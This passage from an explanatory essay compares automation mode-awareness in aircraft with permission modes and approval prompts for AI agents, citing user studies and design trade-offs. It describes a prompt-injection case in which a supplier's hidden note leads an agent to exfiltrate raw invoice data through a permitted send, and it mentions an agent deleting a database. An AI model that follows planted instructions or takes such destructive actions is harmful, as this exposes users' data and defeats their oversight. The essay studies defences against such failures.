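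Thareja and colleagues have not moved any type of action to autopilot, and say they would first need evidence that agents can perform it reliably without correction. They support the approval rules with case studies. In one, a computation that reconstructs images of a black hole failed twice. An agent rebuilt the faulty software packages with the user's approval, and the third run completed all 55 jobs. The approval step worked without preventing the repair, but the case doesn't show how carefully users read the requests. Most of Studio's users so far have been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software.

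Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the content of a request matters. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, then ask to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

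Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media each received one of four types of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
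| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

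The best prompt took about twice as long to answer as the shortest one. The extra 17 seconds would add about 14 minutes over 50 prompts, and the volunteers rated the longer prompts considerably more demanding. People who faced them all day might start to skim, as many of Anthropic's testers apparently did.

### A check at the moment of action

Consent can go out of date between the decision and the action. A check just before the action compares the mode at the time of the decision, or whatever else the decision relied on, with the current state and stops the action if they differ. Claude Code does this when it discards an approval that its classifier gave under an earlier permission mode.

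Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact details that the person reviewed. They also tested an automatic gate that blocks an action if it would break the user's instructions or if the evidence is incomplete. For one agent, the gate reduced the share of unsafe effects that happened from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss in legitimate work.

Studio uses a similar check for privacy. Each conversation record carries a mark showing whether the user has agreed to its storage, and the collection system strips the text if the mark is missing. This works even if the user's session is still running with an old setting.

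The method suits software because a program can include which mode it assumed, whereas turning a wheel doesn't show which mode the pilot has in mind. The MD-88 could have ignored the wheel for a second after each mode change, but that second might matter if the pilot were avoiding another aircraft. For agents, the usual drawback is repeated work, as in the CoAgent tests.

### A log of who changed what

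A log that records each mode change, its time, its source and the previous mode lets people reconstruct what happened. It does little to help a user who is confused now unless they already suspect a change and check the log.

Studio runs every agent under its user's identity, so the facility can trace each job to a person and the agent gets no privileges that the person lacks. But the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, treats an agent's job as the user's, so its record alone may not show whether the user or the agent submitted it. Studio can record the agent's commands in more detail, but does so only for users who agree, because those records include the text of their conversations. The Cursor user who withheld his request ID to protect his code made the same trade-off between privacy and traceability.

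### Announcing every change or only some

The main disagreement is over how many mode changes to announce. Jalaeian and colleagues, in their heuristic on modes, favour a clear notice of every change. One reason, from Sarter and Woods's work, is that pilots can learn what the automation does only if they can see it. Another is that designers may fail to foresee which changes will matter. The FAA, by contrast, recommends announcing "operationally relevant" changes and limiting sounds to special cases. UN Regulation 171 similarly leaves much of a car's status information to the display.

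Much depends on which mode changes count as relevant. If a change is relevant when the operator should act differently at once, the switch to RETARD at Amsterdam was irrelevant for about a minute, because the crew wanted idle thrust anyway. The FAA's broader test for altitude capture is whether the pilot's inputs would have different effects. By that test, RETARD was relevant immediately, because the thrust levers would no longer stay where a pilot put them. Nearly every mode change passes this test, since a mode by definition determines what an input will do. Under this test, the two positions differ mainly over minor steps, such as going from capturing a radio beam to tracking it.

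They also differ over whether people will keep responding to frequent alerts. Suppose a selective system announces 90% of important changes and operators respond to 95% of its rare alerts. Operators would then respond to about 86% of important changes (0.90 × 0.95). Announcing every change does better only if operators still respond to more than 86% of the alerts when most of them require nothing. The pilots with wrist vibration might have managed this in a simulator, but nobody knows whether they would after a year of routine flights.

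The most defensible compromise is to show every change quietly on the permanent display, and to interrupt people only when a task has passed to them or a protection has ended. Even this is hard to get right, because an alert whenever the autothrottle stopped holding the speed would have sounded at Amsterdam, but also just before touchdown on every normal landing. Software using the faulty altimeter's reading could not have distinguished the two. An alert tied to the consequence, such as falling speed or the DC-9's unplanned climb, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on knowing which mode change was dangerous.

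AI agents often give no such intermediate warning. An aircraft drifts from its altitude over many seconds, but an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. For irreversible actions, an enforced limit or a request for consent beforehand is more useful than an alert afterwards.

### Which features researchers have tested with AI agents

| Feature | Evidence with AI agents | Evidence from vehicles |
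|---|---|---|
| Fewer modes | None | Indirect, from gaps in pilots' knowledge |
| One record of the mode | Cases in which copies disagreed, but no comparison | Ship instruments that shared an error |
| Display where the operator looks | None | Eye tracking and accidents |
| Signal at each change | CoAgent's notices, sent to agents rather than people | Simulator experiments with pilots |
| Cause and next change | None | One inconclusive driving experiment |
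| Consent before control moves | Experiments with people answering prompts | The *McCain* collision |
| Check at the moment of action | Software tests of gates and rejected writes | None |
| Log of changes | Used in products and to detect conflicts | Accident investigations |

The tests with agents therefore focus on controlling the agents' actions. Most of the features meant to help people know the current mode come from aviation and may not transfer well to agents. A pilot sits in front of the annunciator for the whole flight, but a developer may leave an agent running and return hours later, long after a ten-second flash has ended.

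Researchers could test this directly by adapting the 747 study. They could switch an agent's permission mode partway through a coding task, vary the signal that announces the switch, and then ask developers which actions the agent may now take without approval.
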